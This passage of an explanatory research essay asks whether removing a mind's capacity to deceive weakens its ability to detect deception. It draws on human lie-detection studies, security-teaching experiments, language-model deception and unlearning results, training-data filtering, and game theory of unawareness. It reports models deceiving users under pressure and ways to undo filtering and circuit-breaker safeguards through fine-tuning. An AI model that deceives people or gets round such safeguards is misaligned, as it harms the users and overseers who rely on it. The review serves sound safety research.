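If people understand deceivers by simulation, step 4 follows almost directly, because the observer uses their own ability to plan a deception while pretending to have the deceiver's aim. If people use a theory instead, an observer might in principle understand deceivers well but be unable to plan a deception.

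This second possibility weakens the argument less than it seems to. Suppose the mind's theory predicts that a forger will stain the paper because buyers check its colour, and will name a gallery that has closed because nobody can ring it. That theory contains most of a plan for forging papers, and the mind only has to adopt the aim. A theory detailed enough to predict a deceiver's next move will often be detailed enough to follow as instructions. A vaguer theory would be safer and could still help the mind notice deception. So for prediction, step 4 is plausible on either account of mindreading.

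The best-known evidence for simulation comes from people who lose an emotion. In 2005 the philosophers Alvin Goldman and Chandra Sripada drew attention to paired deficits, in which a person has trouble both experiencing an emotion and recognising it in faces. A woman known as SM, who has damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain, shows unusually little fear and had difficulty recognising fearful faces. A man known as NK, who had damage to the insula and nearby areas, felt less disgust than most people and was poor at recognising it. Volunteers who took a drug that blocks dopamine, a brain chemical involved in aggression, became worse at recognising angry faces.

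Goldman and Sripada argued that simulation best explains these paired deficits. If you recognise disgust by producing a trace of it in yourself, damage to your ability to feel disgust will also damage your ability to recognise it. A theory-theorist would have to explain why the same damage removes both a feeling and the knowledge of how it looks, while leaving knowledge of other emotions mostly intact.

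Other work on SM weakens the case for fear. She rarely looked at people's eyes, where fear shows most clearly. When researchers told her to look there, she recognised fearful faces as well as anyone else, but the difficulty returned when she could look where she liked. Her amygdala was still damaged, so apparently she could recognise fear without a normal capacity to feel it, as long as she attended to the eyes. Some of the defensive loss after an excision might similarly be a loss of attention, which a reminder could repair.

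Even if simulation explains the remaining cases, feeling disgust is very different from planning a fraud. Goldman describes reading basic emotions from faces as simple and automatic, whereas working out what a dealer intends takes deliberate thought. The damaged brain areas also have other functions, so feeling an emotion and recognising it could fail together just because they rely on adjacent parts of the brain. The paired deficits make step 4 more credible by showing that production and recognition sometimes fail together, but they are weak evidence that this would happen with deception.

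### Whether good liars detect lies better

Studies of lying test the connection more directly. In the experiment that Wright and colleagues first published in 2012, 51 adults played a game in groups of five or six strangers. They first recorded whether they agreed with ten statements, such as that smoking should be banned in public places. On each turn, a card told one player to give either their true opinion or the opposite. The player spoke for about 20 seconds, and the others marked what they heard as true or false. The most believable speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

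The researchers scored the judges with a measure from signal detection theory, which separates skill from a general tendency to trust or distrust people:

$$d' = z(\text{share of lies called lies}) - z(\text{share of truths called lies}).$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so $z(0.5)=0$. Someone who is equally likely to call a truth or a lie a lie scores 0, however suspicious they are. On average, the judges labelled 57.1 percent of lies and 48.9 percent of truths as lies, which gives a $d'$ of about $0.18 + 0.03 = 0.21$. The same formula, applied to everyone else's judgements of one speaker, measures how well they can tell that speaker's lies from truths, so a good liar has a low score.

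Better judges tended to be better liars. The correlation between people's skill as judges and the detectability of their own lies was −0.348. Squaring it gives 0.12, so the two scores shared about 12 percent of their variation. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 51 people, and a rough 95 percent interval runs from −0.08 to −0.57.

The same laboratory repeated the experiment with 75 people, using tablets instead of cards. *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015) reports a stronger correlation of −0.471. It also mentions two earlier studies that found no link between lying and detecting lies, perhaps because they didn't let liars and judges interact. *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals* (Dolan, 2025) describes research that found the link among people in the community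 but not among prisoners. If lying and detecting lies always relied on one ability, the link should appear among prisoners too.

Wright and colleagues call the shared skill a "deception-general" ability. In their first experiment, intelligence, empathy and the ability to identify one's own emotions did not explain it. The researchers tentatively suggest that people build a model of deception through practice and use it both to lie and to judge whether others are lying, which would support step 4. But some of the skill in lying may have been in the delivery. Speakers took an average of 6.5 seconds to start when lying and 4.6 seconds when telling the truth. Those with a smaller gap tended to be harder to catch, and this pattern was clearer in the larger study. A mind could lose the ability to plan a deception without speaking any less smoothly.

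There is also some evidence that practice does not build both skills. Among the 75 participants in the later study, people who found lying more acceptable were better liars (a correlation of −0.245 with detectability) but no better at detecting lies (−0.022). If they lie more often in daily life, the extra practice apparently did not help them detect lies. FORRT's *Not Pollyannas*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports a 2024 replication of a related claim, that trusting people detect lies better. It found that neither trust nor "lie prevalence", which probably means how often a person lies, predicted accuracy. This replication did not retest the link between lying and detecting lies itself.

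Nearly everyone in these experiments could lie, but the average judge was right only 54.1 percent of the time in the first study and 51.5 percent in the second, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Wright and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 24,500 judgements that also found an accuracy of about 54 percent. Being able to deceive is therefore not enough to make someone good at spotting lies in a short speech. If people who lost this ability could only guess, their accuracy would fall by only about four points. The loss could be larger outside the laboratory, where people can compare a story with documents and other witnesses' accounts. Deciding what to compare probably takes more reasoning about deception than watching someone speak does.

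### Whether students taught to attack defend better

Unlike the studies of lying, research on computer security courses has used random assignment. In March 2007, Mink ran two three-day courses at RWTH Aachen University, one in attack and one in defence. Mink grouped about 40 students by how much they already knew about security, then randomly assigned them to one of the courses. The lectures were the same, but many exercises differed. In the part on malware, for instance, the attack group installed an extra rootkit while the defence group searched for rootkits.

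At the end, every student received a Linux system with twelve planted weaknesses, including the fake rootkit, and three configuration tasks. The maximum score was 15 points.

| Students | Attack course | Defence course |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.11 (40.7%) | 5.70 (38.1%) |
| Little prior knowledge | 5.41 (36.1%) | 5.45 (36.3%) |
| More prior knowledge | 6.82 (45.5%) | 5.96 (39.7%) |

The difference between the courses was 0.41 points ($p = 0.529$). If the courses were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time. The advantage was larger among students with more prior knowledge, but the test for whether prior knowledge changed the effect of the course was also far from significant ($p = 0.489$).

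On a written test of security knowledge, the attack group improved its average score by 44 percent and the defence group by 28 percent. Mink tested only the practical exam for statistical significance, so it is unclear how reliable this difference is. Conditions also favoured the attack group. The defence course came first, and computer crashes cut its exercises short. By the time of the attack course the following week, the lecturers had solved most of these problems and had practised their talks. The lecturers also knew the hypothesis, but Mink thinks this probably had little effect because three people shared the teaching and each taught the same topics in both courses.

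The order in which students found the weaknesses is more suggestive. The defence group tended to look early for weak passwords and unneeded network services. The attack group tended to start with malware, and more often found a hidden program that was recording network traffic. Mink had classed finding this program as a problem that required students to apply their knowledge to something new. We would expect this kind of advantage if step 3 is right, but Mink did not test it for significance, and some of the attack students may have practised with similar programs.

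Mink's difficulties in designing the courses may be better evidence for step 4 than the scores. Administrators use password crackers and network scanners to check their own systems, so many tools belonged in both courses. In the web security session, Mink couldn't devise a sensible exercise for the defence group alone, so both groups worked through the same application, which was built to demonstrate common weaknesses. For firewalls, a good attack exercise was hard to create, so both groups practised defence. This overlap also weakened the experiment, because the defence group learned a lot about attacks. For a second run in 2008, Mink separated the courses more clearly, for example by giving password crackers only to the attack group, but the design had changed too much to combine the results of the two runs.

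*Why You Should Start with the Offense*, a paper on security teaching, goes further and argues that attack and defence courses teach the same core concepts. *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?* analysed the work of 75 students at New York University who wrote both a secure program and programs to attack such defences. It found that students who wrote good defences could also write effective attacks, but good attackers did not necessarily write good defences. This fits step 4, because if defence requires the ability to attack plus other skills, good defenders should be able to attack, while some good attackers will lack the other skills. But the better programmers may simply have done well at both tasks, and the study did not test whether removing a student's ability to attack would affect their defences.

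Mink's experiment has the same limitation. Both groups could already think about attacks before the course, and one group then received extra lessons. Extra lessons may add little even if losing the whole capacity would be disastrous, so a small or uncertain benefit from attack training leaves step 5 almost untested.

### Deception and its detection in language models

Researchers could remove a language model's ability to deceive, check that the ability was really gone, and then measure how well the model detected deception by others. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

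Some earlier findings show the two abilities developing together. Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, found that leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, could understand and induce false beliefs in other agents, while earlier models had no strategies for deception. Taylor and Bergen found that models with better reasoning tended to misrepresent their moves more often. These findings are what we would expect if step 4 were true, but larger models with more training improve at almost everything, so two abilities can grow together without either depending on the other. *An Assessment of Model-On-Model Deception* (2024) found that models across a wide range of capability could be deceived, so greater capability did not make them immune.

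Tang and Khanna come closest to the missing experiment, but they removed the models' own deception and did not test whether the models could spot a liar. They did test a modest form of noticing, by checking whether the models' reasoning still mentioned the user who was pressing for a false answer. The table compares the method that made the models blind to their context with the one that taught them to acknowledge the pressure.

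| Measure | Model | Before | Context-blind method | Acknowledging method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers (%) | QwQ | 66.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Deceptive answers (%) | R1 | 50.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Reasoning that mentions the user (%) | QwQ | 99.8 | 34 | 99.4 |
| Reasoning that mentions the user (%) | R1 | 91.1 | 14 | 97.8 |
| Secrets kept, out of 30 | QwQ | 27 | 2 | 28 |
| Secrets kept, out of 30 | R1 | 28 | 2 | 25 |

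When a context-blind model had to play a friend who knew about a surprise, it answered like an outside assistant and often gave the surprise away. The other method avoided most of this damage, so a model can lose its deceptive behaviour and still notice pressure to deceive.

This is encouraging for a mind that wants to lose only its willingness to deceive, but we can learn little from it about excision, because the models kept the capacity to deceive. Those tested on role-play, fiction and games could still say false things when the task called for it.

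Sondej and Yang's model could no longer produce a hazardous answer but could still pick it out of a list. This hints that a model can recognise a fact it can no longer produce, at least for single facts and in an easy test. Choosing the right answer from four options is closer to noticing than to predicting what an opponent will do.

### What kind of defence remains

Step 5 can support a strong or a weak conclusion. The strong conclusion is that excision leaves the mind with no defence. The weak one is that excision makes the mind worse at defending itself against new forms of the target reasoning. The difference is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that a share $n$ of the attacks on a mind take new forms, and that the mind catches a share $k$ of the familiar attacks and a share $q$ of the new ones. Then

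$$\text{share of attacks caught} = (1-n)\,k + n\,q.$$

The strong conclusion implies that both $k$ and $q$ fall to zero, while the weak one implies only that $q$ falls. For example, suppose 20 percent of attacks are new and the mind catches 90 percent of familiar ones. If removing the domain lowers the share of new attacks it catches from 50 to 10 percent, the share of all attacks it catches falls from 82 to 74 percent.

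The evidence counts against the strong conclusion. Lists of known scams, routine checks and general suspicion protect a mind that doesn't understand how deceivers think, and the detector in *Rift* caught newly invented lies without modelling the liar's reasons. People who are fully able to deceive also rely on such aids, because they do little better than chance at spotting lies from a speaker's words and manner alone.

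The weak conclusion is more likely than not to be true, at least for prediction. Its main support is the argument that a detailed theory of a deceiver's next move is already most of a plan for deceiving. This is the main support because it holds whether people understand others by simulation or by theory. The correlations between lying and detecting lies, and the overlap between tools for attack and defence, also support the conclusion, but neither shows that removing one ability would damage the other. Mink's randomised experiment found no reliable difference.

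Even under the weak conclusion, the loss can be serious. If 80 percent of attacks were new, the same drop in $q$ would cut the share of all attacks caught from 58 to 26 percent, and opponents who knew what had been removed from the mind would have a strong reason to invent new attacks.

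## Recognising what was never learned

Nobody has removed a model's ability to deceive and then tested whether it can still spot a deceiver. Researchers can run a similar test for other subjects by filtering a subject out of the training data, then checking whether the model can still notice it, tell its kinds apart or predict what comes next. Filtering makes a cleaner test than unlearning because a filtered model has no traces of lost knowledge and no damage from editing.

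The results seem to conflict. Models trained on little toxic language are worse at recognising it, but models trained on almost no medical text can tell it from other text nearly as well as models trained on plenty of it.

### Toxic language

Developers often remove insults, slurs and threats from training text so that their models won't produce them. A 2023 study found that this filtering also makes models worse at identifying toxic text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on that finding. The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 percent.

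Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxicity. To measure the change inside the network, the researchers fitted linear probes to each of the model's attention heads, the parts that combine information from different words. When 4chan text made up 25 percent of the training data, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate on average, but more heads had high accuracy.

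Li and colleagues explain the improvement with superposition, the crowding of features in a network. They trained a toy network to hold 12 features in 4 dimensions and measured how far each feature's direction $v_i$ overlapped with its closest neighbour:

$$E_i = \max_{j\neq i} |v_i\cdot v_j|.$$

Even when twelve directions are spread as evenly as possible in four dimensions, their average overlap is at least $\sqrt{(12-4)/(11\times 4)} \approx 0.43$. Features overlapped less with others as they became more common in the training data. If large models work the same way, a model trained on few insults would represent toxicity along a direction that it also uses for other things. That would make toxicity harder to detect and harder to suppress without side effects.

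To test suppression, the researchers steered the models by shifting the activations of selected heads away from toxicity as the models wrote. The table shows the toxicity of the models' continuations, on a scale from 0 to 100, and their loss on ordinary text, which rises as steering damages them.

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity of output | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
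| Clean only | Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| Clean only | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Weak steering of the model trained with 4chan text worked better than strong steering of the clean model and did much less damage. When 4chan text made up more than 10 percent of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's level. Leaving out 4chan lowered the unsteered model's toxicity only from 49.5 to 41.4 (first and fourth rows), so filtering weakened the model's ability to recognise toxicity but removed little of its tendency to produce toxic text.

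The models with more 4chan text had also been trained on more text overall, which might explain some of their advantage. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem by keeping the total amount of text fixed. Near the end of OLMo 1B's training, they replaced about 5 percent of the remaining text with Reddit discussions that the developers' toxicity filter had rejected. Recognition of toxicity did not improve in a version given only the harmless sentences from Reddit, but it did improve in the versions also given the toxic ones.

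The two versions that recognised toxicity best never practised writing it. Wang and colleagues labelled each token as risky or safe, and in the simpler version they counted only the safe tokens in the training loss:

$$L = -\sum_{i\ \text{safe}} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

The risky tokens stay in the text that the model reads. Suppose someone posts an insult and the next commenter says a moderator deleted it. The model isn't trained to predict the insult, but it predicts "deleted" better if it represents the earlier comment as an insult. The other version also penalised the model for giving the most toxic tokens a high probability. The models trained with each version recognised toxicity better and produced less of it than a model trained on the same discussions in the usual way.

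This weakens one premise of the dual-use argument, that recognising a kind of reasoning takes the same capacity as engaging in it. For toxicity, recognition required exposure but not practice. But the tests covered only the first grade of recognition, noticing that a comment is toxic, and did not cover predicting what a bully would do next. Wang and colleagues also measured recognition with a probe fitted to 8,000 labelled comments, so somebody who already understood toxicity had to supply the labels.

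### Removing medicine

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to produce models that knew biology but no medicine. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages, and used a small classifier to find the medical material. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, which models of this size barely learn.

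They filtered the pages in three ways. Document filtering drops any page the classifier judges to be medical. Token masking keeps every page but does not train the model to predict the medical tokens, much as Wang and colleagues did with insults. Token removal replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Filtering by token is more precise because most pages mix medical and non-medical words. Only about 23 percent of the pages contained no medical tokens, and about half of the tokens on the pages that document filtering dropped were not medical.

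To measure how much medicine the models had missed, Rathi and Radford asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{computation spent on the filtered model}}{\text{computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss}}.$$

At 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. An unfiltered model could have matched the poor performance of the token-removal model with less than a seven-thousandth of the training. The slowdown grew with model size because unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than filtered ones.

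The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no noticeable effect in other sciences or the humanities. This is much less collateral loss than most unlearning methods cause, though multiple-choice questions can miss a lot.

The models did even worse when they had to write answers. One trained with token masking attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three kinds of filtered model discussed low temperatures, as if "cold" meant cold weather.

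### Noticing a subject without understanding it

The filtered models had learned almost no medicine, but their activations still distinguished it from other subjects. Rathi and Radford fitted linear probes to about two million labelled tokens. Probes on the filtered models were only slightly worse at separating medical tokens from the rest than probes on the unfiltered models, and the gap shrank as the models grew.

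In a second test, the researchers examined whether the models could act on this distinction. They trained the largest models to refuse health questions in a single sentence and to answer general questions normally, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more general questions. The model trained with token masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model generalised badly, refusing general questions almost as often as health questions.

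Rathi and Radford attribute the difference between medicine and toxicity to how familiar the words are. A model that has never trained on medical words can pick out a medical question because the question contains unfamiliar words. A toxic comment usually contains words that appeared many times in harmless sentences in the training data. Every word of "people like you ruin everything" is common, so the model can recognise the insult only from how the words are used.

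This might also explain the trouble with document filtering. That filter leaves medical words scattered through the remaining pages and removes a lot of ordinary text, so the words unfamiliar to the model are no longer the same as the medical words. But some of the trouble came from how the models learned to refuse. When the researchers trained the same models to output a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused general questions.

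Familiarity should be little help in telling two unfamiliar subjects apart. Rathi and Radford tested this too, by fitting probes to distinguish neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Models trained with token filtering did substantially worse than both the unfiltered and the document-filtered models, although all were about equally good at telling either subject from non-medical text. So thorough filtering preserved the first grade of recognition, noticing, but damaged the second, telling kinds apart. The document-filtered models apparently learned something about which diseases belong together from the medical words that filtering left behind.

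This last test was run only on the smallest models, with 61 million weights. The gap in telling medical from non-medical tokens was also widest in those models and shrank with size, so larger models might recover some ability to tell neurology from infectious disease. They would still have to learn the difference from somewhere, such as the non-medical words around the missing ones.

The good result on noticing offers a mind only limited protection, because the models didn't use the information in their activations until someone trained them to. Before that, they answered the question about Covid with confident nonsense. A mind that had lost a subject might also need someone else to teach it which kinds of unfamiliarity should worry it. Unfamiliarity is also a vague warning. Suppose a mind without any knowledge of art fraud finds an unfamiliar term in a painting's ownership papers. The term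 might be part of a forger's story or an ordinary word for a type of varnish. If the mind had also given up two or three other subjects, it might not know which of the missing subjects the term belonged to.

### Predicting what comes next

Protein models offer a rough test of the third grade of recognition, which is predicting the next step. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in missing ones, much as other language models predict words. It can also estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. For viruses, such estimates can help defenders against disease identify dangerous mutations.

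*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* compares models trained with and without viral proteins, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion weights. It scores each model by how well its ranking of mutations correlates with laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. In the largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124, while predictions for other proteins stayed about the same. As model size increased, filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as unfiltered models on viral proteins, compared with 99 percent as much on other proteins.

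The loss varied widely. For retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, the correlation fell by an average of 0.342 over six sets of measurements. For the family that includes influenza, it fell by only 0.018 over nine sets. Filtering also harmed predictions of viral fitness more than predictions of protein stability. One plausible reason is that stability depends on physics that all proteins share, so a model can learn much of it from bacterial and animal proteins, whereas fitness depends on what the virus has to do.

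If the same is true of deception, a mind that had lost its knowledge of deception might still predict the parts of a fraud that follow from general knowledge. For example, it could work out that a dealer will run short of money, but not that the dealer will bring in a fake expert. This is only an analogy, because viruses don't plan, and predicting a mutation's effect doesn't require a model of anyone's intentions.

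Further training on the missing viral families restored the lost performance and cost at most about 80 dollars in computing time for the largest model. The researchers estimate that undoing the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about 50 dollars per attempt, if suitable training text were available. Getting that text may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP benchmark and its datasets, which they used in their own attempts to undo the filter, cost over 200,000 dollars to create. A defender could therefore recover a lost subject quickly, but only if they already had the training text when an attack began.

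### Supplying the missing passage

A filtered model can sometimes answer questions without relearning anything, if it can read the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert who hadn't seen the abstract and trivial for one who had. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well when they could read the abstract.

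This is a safety weakness, because an attacker can paste in the missing information or let the model search for it. O'Brien and colleagues addressed it by adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations when they start to represent a forbidden subject. Models with both safeguards resisted answering correctly even when given the answer. But none of the safeguards held when the researchers both fine-tuned the models on the missing subject and supplied the abstract.

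The same result is encouraging for defence, at least with filtering. A filtered mind could still understand a warning it was given, while a mind with circuit breaking might be unable to use one. Noticing that something is unfamiliar is therefore more valuable to a filtered mind, because it can prompt the mind to look the subject up.

The test was easy, however, because a model could answer the questions by finding the right sentence in the abstract. A defender often needs to do more than that. An article on how forgers age paper would help a buyer inspect a document, but the buyer would still have to predict what a forger who had read the same article would do instead. O'Brien and colleagues did not test that kind of prediction.

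Their work also gives a reason to be careful with multiple-choice tests of recognition. On the original WMDP biology questions, always choosing the longest option gets 46 percent correct, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also had the models score each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models performed at chance. When a model that can't produce an answer still picks it from a list, as in Sondej and Yang's unlearning experiment, some of its success may come from clues in the options, such as their length.

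### Whether deception is more like medicine or toxicity

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish precise knowledge from propensities, which also separates medicine from toxicity. Their distinction is mainly about what filtering prevents a model from doing, while Rathi and Radford's is about what a filtered model can recognise. The two are compatible, and under both, most deception looks more like toxicity than medicine.

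Lies consist mainly of ordinary words. "The gallery has closed, but I kept the receipt" is the same sentence whether the dealer is honest or not. In this respect deception is even harder to recognise than toxicity, because a reader can often recognise an insult from its words and context, whereas a lie depends on what the speaker believes. The filtered models' answers about colds suggest what could happen with deception, since the models fell back on a word's familiar meaning when its use was unfamiliar.

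Deceptive statements may differ slightly in style from honest ones, but style is easy to change. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, found that a language model could reword deceptive statements so that an automatic classifier took them for truthful ones. People's rewordings showed that they had a working model of deception, though they couldn't describe it when asked. If people can't say what marks a statement as deceptive, they will struggle to write a rule that filters such statements out.

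Filtering for deception would be difficult in any case. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that whether a text is harmful depends on its context. Rathi and Radford's classifier had a mild form of this problem with words like "virus", which can belong to medicine or to computing, but the surrounding medical vocabulary was enough for it to do well. However, it detected text about medicine rather than text that teaches a model to practise it. With deception, those could be very different. A legal definition of fraud is about deception but teaches little of it, while a story about a child hiding a broken vase may teach a lot without ever mentioning lying.

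Even a perfect filter on training data might not remove the ability it targets. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on datasets with different shares of unsafe pictures, such as violent or sexual ones. They tested each generator with 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to elicit unsafe images. When 9.6 percent of the training pictures were unsafe, 26.4 percent of the output was unsafe. When none of the training pictures were unsafe, 16.6 percent of the output still was. Removing every picture that any of four classifiers flagged lowered this only to 13.6 percent.

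Part of the remainder came from a separate component that interprets the prompts and that the researchers had not trained. Using a safer version of this component reduced the figure from 16.6 to 9.6 percent. Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the generator's ability to combine harmless elements into something unsafe. A mind could probably assemble a lie from harmless parts in the same way.

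If so, filtering could leave a mind worse off than either full knowledge or full ignorance would. It would still be able to deceive, but with a poor concept of deception. Similarly, Li and colleagues' clean model still produced toxic text and was harder to steer away from it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, try to avoid such gaps by rewriting harmful material instead of only discarding it. For example, they turned a web page showing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.

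Maini and colleagues combined this with several other changes to the training, and the combination lowered the success rate of attacks on their model from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. That figure doesn't show how much the rewriting contributed. But rewriting is a better way to handle deception than deletion, since a mind can learn from an explained example what a lie looks like and why someone told it.

Some kinds of deception, such as money laundering, document forgery and malicious software, resemble medicine in having technical vocabularies that most texts never use. A filter could find much of the writing on these subjects, and a mind that had never read it might notice the unfamiliar terms when somebody used them. It is unknown whether filtering can separate attack from defence in such fields. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists offensive hacking and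 defensive security as an unsolved case, because the skills are closely intertwined. It also mentions an ineffective attempt at filtering in gpt-oss, a pair of open models from OpenAI, so good results in one model may not carry over to another.

The newest work doesn't settle the matter either. Glarou and Jaggi, whose method makes a filtered subject harder to relearn, also targeted medicine, and their models had up to about a billion weights. They caution that their results may not extend to dangerous subjects or larger models.

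Medicine is also unusually easy to recognise as unfamiliar, because people who ask health questions don't try to hide the topic. A deceiver, however, has good reason to avoid words that might raise suspicion. A mind that relied on unfamiliarity to detect deception might therefore miss a forger who spoke plainly, even if it caught a careless one who used the jargon of the trade.

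## Facing an adversary who can think what you cannot

Rathi and Radford tested their filtered models on texts that were not written to fool them. But a mind that deals with others may face an opponent who knows what reasoning the mind has removed and chooses every move to exploit the gap. Game theorists call the weaker player's condition unawareness, and their models help work out how much it harms that player and when it might be an advantage.

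### Unawareness and low probability

Unawareness, according to Schipper (2013), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, is a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. A buyer who wonders whether a painting's papers are fake lacks information. A buyer who has never thought of fake papers is unaware. If $K(E)$ means knowing that $E$ is true, a person is unaware of $E$ when she doesn't know it and doesn't know that she doesn't know it:

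$$U(E) = \neg K(E)\cap \neg K\neg K(E).$$

The buyer who wonders about the papers is therefore not unaware, because she knows that she doesn't know whether they are fake.

The difference between unawareness and a low probability matters when evidence arrives. Suppose a buyer puts the chance of fake papers at 1 percent, then notices a stain that is 20 times as likely on fake papers as on genuine ones. The odds go from 1:99 to 20:99, so the chance rises to about 17 percent. A buyer who is unaware that papers can be faked has no probability to raise, so he doesn't treat the stain as evidence of forgery.

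Being unaware of a possibility also differs from giving it no chance. Schipper distinguishes the two by a person's preferences between bets. A buyer who is certain that the papers are genuine doesn't care what a bet pays if they are fake, but does care what it pays if they are genuine. An unaware buyer ignores both payments, because neither possibility occurs to her. This would be hard to test on a real person, since explaining the bet could make her aware.

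Standard game theory assumes that every player is aware of every possible move. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) drops this assumption. In its first example, player A can stop or continue. If A stops, both players get 1. If A continues, B chooses between an outcome that gives A 0 and B 2, and one that gives A 2 and B 3. B prefers the second, so A should continue. But if A is unaware that B has this option, A expects 0 from continuing and stops. Both players then get less than they could have, even though neither was trying to harm the other.

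Halpern and Rêgo predict behaviour by assuming that each player does the best they can in the game they believe they are playing. They also assume that players never forget a move they once knew about. Excision breaks that second assumption, so their model fits a mind that has already lost a domain better than it fits the removal itself.

### A trade that might be a cheat

Suppose a mind makes a series of trades. An honest trade is worth 4 to the mind and a cheat costs it 10. Before each trade, it can pay 1 for a check that exposes any cheat in time to cancel the trade. If a share $p$ of the trades are cheats, the average results are

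$$\text{checking: } 3(1-p) - p = 3-4p, \qquad \text{not checking: } 4(1-p)-10p = 4-14p.$$

Checking is better when $p$ is above 0.1. An aware mind checks only then, and saves its money otherwise. An unaware mind never checks, because it sees nothing to check for. The table compares both minds with one that checks every trade without understanding why.

| Average result per trade | No cheats ($p=0$) | Half are cheats ($p=0.5$) | All are cheats ($p=1$) |
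|---|---|---|---|
| Aware mind | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Unaware mind | 4 | −3 | −10 |
| Always checks, catches every cheat | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Always checks, catches half of them | 3 | −1.5 | −6 |

Unawareness costs nothing while cheating is rare, since the aware mind doesn't check then either. It costs 4 per trade when half the trades are cheats and 9 when all of them are. (The mind can't refuse to trade in this example. If it could, an aware mind would refuse once $p$ passed 0.75, where even checked trades lose money on average.)

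These comparisons hold the cheating rate $p$ fixed, but an opponent can choose it. Suppose the opponent gains from a successful cheat and loses something if the mind catches it. It can't cheat an aware mind much more than a tenth of the time, because above that rate the mind would check every trade. At $p=0.1$ the aware mind gets 2.6 per trade whether it checks or not, though it has to check often enough to keep cheating risky. An opponent who knows that the mind is unaware can cheat every time without being caught, so $p$ rises to 1 and the mind gets −10 per trade. The difference is 12.6 per trade, which is larger than the 9 in the table because awareness also deters cheating.

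A mind that plans to give up its understanding of cheating could first adopt a rule to check every trade. This recovers the whole loss when cheating is common, at a cost of 1 per honest trade. But the check has to work on tricks that the mind can no longer conceive. If it catches a share $c$ of the cheats, each missed cheat costs 11, including the wasted check, and the average result is

$$3(1-p) - p\,[\,c + 11(1-c)\,] = 3-14p+10cp.$$

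With $c=0.5$ and $p=0.5$ this gives −1.5, compared with 1 for a check that always works. A check that catches nothing leaves the mind worse off than not checking. As opponents learn what the check misses, $c$ will fall, and the mind will keep spending effort on a check it can't improve.

A mind might also know that it is missing something without knowing what. Halpern and Rêgo represent this by adding a "virtual move" to the player's picture of the game. The player believes the opponent has a move that the player can't describe, and guesses what its results would be worth. They compare this to a chess program that looks a certain number of moves ahead and then estimates how good the position is. In war, a side that can't conceive of the enemy's new technology may still suspect that the enemy has something new, and offer peace.

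In the trade example, the virtual move would be "something may go wrong and cost me 10". If the mind thinks this happens more than a tenth of the time, checking is justified. But the mind has to get the size and frequency of the loss from somewhere, such as its past losses or a note from before the excision, and neither number will help it invent a better check.

### Opponents who know about the gap

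In the models in *Unawareness, Beliefs and Games* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2007), a player with a narrow view of the world chooses without regard to anything outside it, and players with a wider view must adapt to that choice. Heifetz and colleagues call this "the tyranny of the unaware". The unaware player can benefit from it, but in the trade example the opponent adapts by cheating every time.

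Opponents may also gain just by keeping quiet. *Games with Unawareness* (Feinberg, 2021) describes a baker, Alice, who has agreed to deliver to Bob's coffee shop on Monday. Normally the deal is worth 1 to her and 2 to him. That morning Bob sees roadworks, which Alice doesn't know about, that give the delivery a 50 percent chance of failing. If Bob tells her, she can invoke a clause on unforeseen events and deliver on Tuesday at full price. She then gains 3 and he loses 2. If he says nothing, she sets out as usual. Half the time they get their normal gains, and half the time she loses 1 and he loses 2, so each averages 0. Bob is therefore better off by 2 on average than if he had told her, and Alice is worse off by 3.

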